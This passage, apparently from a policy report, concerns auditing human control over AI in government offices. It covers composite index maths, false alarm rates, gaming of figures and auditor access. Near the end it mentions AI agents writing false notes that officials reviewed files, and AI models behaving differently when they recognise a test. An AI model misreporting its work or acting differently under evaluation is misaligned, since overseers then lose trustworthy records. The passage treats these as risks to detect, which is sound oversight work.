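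An AI audit could use vignettes about imaginary offices, such as one where officials spend two minutes on each draft and change 3 per cent of them. But the statistical model cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. If all five had relied on the same ministry press release, or had asked the same AI model for help, their agreement would make them look reliable. Experts also often give one rating to a whole era, so counting every year separately would exaggerate how often they agree. Pemstein and colleagues therefore treat a stretch of years with unchanged ratings as a single observation.

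### How the rule of combination changes the score

A composite index is a single score built from several indicators by a stated rule. Suppose an analyst converts four indicators into human-control scores, where 1 means that people have full control and 0 that they have none, and an office scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary (arithmetic) average is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.70

The geometric average multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root:

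(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^¼ = 0.52

Reporting only the lowest score would give the office 0.1, which makes sense if that score is for something officials cannot work without, such as access to records. If it is for a skill officials seldom need, 0.70 may be fairer.

The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric average affected a 2026 pilot index of how vulnerable democracies are to AI-amplified backsliding. The index scored 27 countries on five pressures, including economic inequality and polarisation, and used the arithmetic average. New Zealand ranked 10th, but would have ranked 19th with a geometric average because its score for polarisation was relatively weak. Most other choices, such as how to weight the indicators or fill gaps in the data, hardly affected the ranking.

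Every composite also implies a rate of exchange between its parts. With an arithmetic average, a gain of 0.01 on any score offsets a loss of 0.01 on any other. With the geometric average in the example, a gain of 0.01 on the weakest score raises the composite as much as a gain of about 0.09 on one of the strong scores. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026), which proposes a composite for economic planning, quotes a standing objection that nobody can judge such an index unless its designers disclose these rates. A minister might reject an index, for example, after learning that better staff training can fully offset losing the power to switch a system off.

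A combined score also needs a rule for missing figures. The pilot index left out any indicator for which a country had no figure, without penalty. The same rule would reward a ministry for keeping a bad result secret. If a ministry published two scores of 0.8 and withheld a third of 0.2, its average would be 0.8 instead of 0.6. An auditor who does not know the third score could publish the possible range of the average, from 0.53 if the missing score is 0 to 0.87 if it is 1. A ministry with a good result would then have a reason to release it.

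### What existing trackers leave out

Several organisations already publish indices about AI and government, though mostly for purposes other than detecting AI rule. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the main ones. Stanford's AI Index follows research, investment and adoption. Oxford Insights assesses how ready governments are to use AI in the public sector, and a country might score very well on this even if AI made every public decision.

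The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on policies, civil society involvement and background conditions such as the rule of law, and deducts points for government use of systems that pose an unacceptable risk. Across 135 countries, the average score was about 35 out of 100. The researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of the cases where a country had an active framework on a topic. Human oversight is one of the topics, so the index can help show whether a government has promised oversight and begun to arrange it. It does not assess individual AI systems, and an office with an excellent oversight policy could still have a catch rate of 10 per cent. The data stop in September 2025, before the United Arab Emirates announced its plan to move half of government services to AI agents.

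The pilot index that ranked New Zealand does not cover AI inside the executive branch, although its makers think this worth adding. It also treats AI as a tool that people use. The website *Tracking AI Influence* comes closer to tracking AI rule, because it is meant to collect measures of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society as signs of gradual disempowerment. Such broad measures could reveal a general shift, but an inspector would still need figures for each office to know which ones to inspect.

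*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes an index of power among technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. The index deliberately excludes the power of algorithms, so it could show a company gaining influence over a ministry but not an AI system doing so. Their argument about format is still useful. They think a single index can attract public attention and help policymakers set priorities, as the Human Development Index has done. But they warn that power has several dimensions, which may not be comparable, and that a single number for one actor's total power would mean little. They therefore plan to publish a profile of each actor's power, with separate figures for each relationship and a written explanation.

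### Two ministries with the same score

A profile reports the indicators side by side without merging them. The two ministries in this table are invented. The pensions ministry uses AI for nearly everything, while the transport ministry uses it only to decide whether people with medical conditions may keep their driving licences.

| | Pensions ministry | Transport ministry |
|---|---|---|
| AI share | 90% | 10% |
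| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
| Share of the AI's work that staff could take over | 60% | 30% |
| Time from an order to a verified change | 10 days | 200 days |

A composite could combine the share of decisions made without AI, the catch rate and the share of the AI's work that staff could take over. The pensions ministry would score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6 on these, and the transport ministry 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so both would average 0.50. The transport ministry would score higher if the analyst gave the first indicator slightly more than a third of the weight and split the rest equally, and the pensions ministry would score higher if the first indicator got slightly less than a third. The geometric averages are 0.36 for pensions and 0.43 for transport, so an analyst using them would send an inspector to the pensions ministry, which has the lower score.

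The profile suggests going to the transport ministry first. The AI there may well be settling the medical cases, because officials miss most of its errors and few of them could decide such a case alone. AI also drafts most pension decisions, but people are probably still in charge of those, because officials catch most of the AI's errors, can get the system changed within days and could do over half of its work themselves.

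AI errors do less damage in the transport ministry for now. Suppose each ministry makes 10,000 decisions and the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of those it drafts. In the pensions ministry, 450 drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 90 of them. In the transport ministry, 50 are wrong and reviewers miss 35. But if the transport ministry raised its AI share to 90 per cent without improving its checks, reviewers would miss 315 errors. The profile therefore gives the transport minister a specific reason to train reviewers before buying more AI.

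Profiles are harder to summarize than a single score, and a reader with 200 of them will want some way to sort them. *Beyond headcount and human capital* prints the components beside the composite score, so that a planner can trace a low score to its cause. An audit office could do the same and use the composite only to decide which profiles to read first.

### Levels, trends and the time left to respond

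Some thresholds follow from the indicators' definitions. The threshold for AI's share of decisions is half, and the threshold for replacement time is the longest interruption people can tolerate. The catch rate has no such threshold, so it is best compared with the rate at which reviewers caught errors before they had AI. Nobody has established the tipping points for society as a whole. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might reveal a loss of control before its worst effects occur.

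V-Dem already has a rule for detecting trends. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) look for yearly changes of more than 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy. They report that a country is becoming more or less democratic only if these changes add up to more than 0.1 within several years, so that they don't mistake noise in the data for a real change. Once a country crosses this higher threshold, they date the trend from the year the change began.

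If an audit office applied this rule to a human-control score that fell by 0.03 a year, it would raise the alarm in the fourth year. If the score fell by 0.009 a year, no single change would be large enough to count, and the score could fall by 0.18 over 20 years without an alarm. An audit office worried about gradual change should therefore also compare each score with its value in a fixed starting year.

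Trend alarms also stop once a change is complete. Nord and colleagues point out that in Russia and Türkiye the move towards autocracy ended because it had succeeded. If the share of a ministry's decisions settled by AI reached 95 per cent and stayed there, the trend would be flat, so an alarm also needs a threshold for the level. Old data can hide a change too. V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so its 2025 score for the United States partly reflects the 2024 election. A profile should give the date of each figure, because a catch rate measured before the model was last changed may no longer apply.

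Small samples make trends harder to confirm. The V-Dem Institute's *V-Dem Methodology* treats a difference between two estimates as real when their ranges of uncertainty do not overlap. Suppose a ministry's catch rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent, with 200 independent seeded errors in each test. The ranges are about 33 to 47 per cent and 24 to 36 per cent, which overlap, so the fall would not pass V-Dem's test. But the fall of 10 points is larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 9 points, so it is probably real. V-Dem's stricter rule is sensible for a public accusation, but the second calculation is good enough for deciding to test again.

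Alarms need to come earlier where the loss would be hard to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish low human influence at one moment from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic means of restoring it. An auditor can allow for this by working back from the time a government would need to respond:

alarm level = minimum acceptable level + yearly fall × years needed to respond

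Suppose a benefits office must be able to decide 20 per cent of its claims without AI to cover the urgent ones. Its fallback capacity is 60 per cent and falls by 8 points a year. If getting a budget and training new staff would take three years, the alarm level is 20 + 8 × 3 = 44 per cent, which the office will reach in two years. Waiting until capacity hit 20 per cent would leave the office below its minimum while it got the budget and trained the staff. In RAND's end state, where AI systems alone are decisive for every choice, an alarm could come too late for people to act on it.

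### Why most early alarms would be false

If few offices are under AI control, even a good test will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose AI settles most decisions in 100 of a country's 10,000 public offices. A test that detects 90 per cent of these offices (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will flag 90 offices correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | AI settles most decisions | People settle most decisions | Total |
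|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, because AI settles most of the decisions in only about one in a thousand offices without an alarm.

More of the same test's alarms would be correct if AI rule were more common. If AI settled most decisions in 20 per cent of the offices, 82 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Alarms are therefore most likely to be false early on, when AI rule is still rare and people have the most time to act.

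Frequent testing also leads to more false alarms. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an office each month, and the months are independent, 46 per cent of sound offices will have at least one false alarm in a year. An audit office could require two alarms in a row, but it would then take longer to notice a real problem.

A second test helps most if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose auditors apply a second, equally accurate test to the 585 flagged offices. If its errors are unrelated, it will confirm 81 of the real cases and about 25 of the false ones, so 77 per cent of the confirmed alarms will be correct. But if both tests rely on the same faulty logs, the second may repeat half of the false alarms, and only about 25 per cent of the confirmed alarms will be correct. A seeded-error test and a withdrawal drill are therefore a better pair than two statistics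 from the same database. In both scenarios, raising an alarm only when both tests flag an office would miss 19 of the 100 real cases.

Alarms can be worth investigating even if only 15 per cent of them are correct. If an investigation costs £20,000, investigating every alarm costs about £130,000 for each real case found. That is cheap if an undetected case would deprive thousands of people of benefits, but expensive for an office that issues fishing permits. Switching off the AI after every alarm would be much worse, because about 85 per cent of the affected offices would lose a useful system for no reason. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, and any decision about the system should be based on the findings.

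### When the figures are wrong

These calculations assume that nobody has manipulated the data, but officials may change their behaviour once a figure affects their budget or reputation. Suppose a government requires officials to override at least 5 per cent of AI recommendations. An office that would have overridden 20 recommendations in 1,000 could meet the quota by adding a sentence to 30 more letters and counting each edit as an override.

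Counting only changed outcomes would stop this, but officials might then meet the quota by reversing 30 decisions at random, which could be worse. If the AI is right in 95 per cent of cases, about 28 of those claimants would get a wrong decision. A government that wants better review should instead set a target for the catch rate and limit how many sound recommendations reviewers may reject.

Agencies that grade themselves have a conflict of interest. Cukierman and colleagues sent their questionnaire to specialists in various central banks, so some respondents were probably rating their own employer. Costa Rica got the second-highest score of the 23 countries, 0.81 out of 1. Yet in the 1980s it changed its central bank governor every two and a half years on average, and its inflation averaged 23 per cent. An outsider should look into a gap like this, though it does not prove that the respondents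 were biased. If agencies have to supply their own figures, an auditor could re-grade a random tenth of them and publish the average difference.

AI systems may also produce the records that auditors use to assess them. An agent that decides claims might write a note on each file stating that an official reviewed it. If the note is wrong, the agency's statistics on human review will be wrong too, even if nobody meant to deceive. Separate software should therefore record what appeared on the official's screen and what the official did, and send the auditor a copy every day so neither the agency nor the vendor can alter it later.

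The auditor can then compare a sample of the agent's notes with records that the agent did not write, such as bank payments, letters that claimants received and staff rotas. If 2 per cent of the notes are false, a random sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one false note. A single note recording a review by an official who was on holiday that day would justify a wider search.

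AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so test cases should look like ordinary cases. The auditor should also compare the test results with a sample of the system's real decisions.

### Who could audit, and with what access

Most countries would have to build or strengthen an institution to do this. Adams and colleagues found that only 28 of the 135 countries had independent bodies to oversee AI, and that fewer than one in five required disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. But many countries have a national audit office, an ombudsman or a data protection authority that could take on part of this work. Sweden's audit office has counted automated decisions, and Australia's ombudsman has traced wrongful benefit cancellations to outdated software. A technical team could support several such bodies.

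Each measure requires different access:

| To measure | The auditor needs | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| AI share | Counts of decisions, and logs that link AI drafts to final decisions | Agency and vendor |
| Catch rate | Permission to put test cases in the queue, and a way to stop them before a letter or payment goes out | Agency |
| Control of the options | The options that the system discarded, and its standing instructions | Agency and vendor |
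| Dependence | Contracts, and the names of the model and cloud behind each service | Agency and vendor |
| Fallback capacity | Authority to order a drill, and staffing records | Agency |
| Ability to change the system | A private set of closed cases to run on the live system, and a history of changes to its instructions | Agency, vendor and developer |

Governments should secure this access before they sign a contract. Afterwards, a vendor can refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did over its credit scores. Auditors also usually need help from the company that trained the model for some tests, such as checking whether retraining would change a system's refusals.

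The auditor should publish the thresholds before collecting any data, because a government that has seen the results could choose thresholds that its ministries pass. Parliament could set the auditor's budget and let it publish without a minister's approval. These protections might exist only on paper, as the Argentine governor's four-year term did, so outsiders could record how often the government replaces the head of the audit body and whether this tends to follow a critical report.

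Defence and intelligence agencies cannot publish their prompts or let outsiders browse their logs. Instead, inspectors with security clearance could run the same tests and report in private to a parliamentary committee. The public would have to trust the committee, but at least someone outside the agency would know the results.

Privacy limits access in civilian offices, because files on disability or child custody are among the most sensitive a government holds. Auditors could do much of their work at the agency and take away only totals. Researchers and journalists could get anonymised results, or permission to run invented cases on a copy of the system. Their work can prompt official action. In Sweden, journalists' findings about the fraud model were among the regulator's reasons for opening an inquiry.
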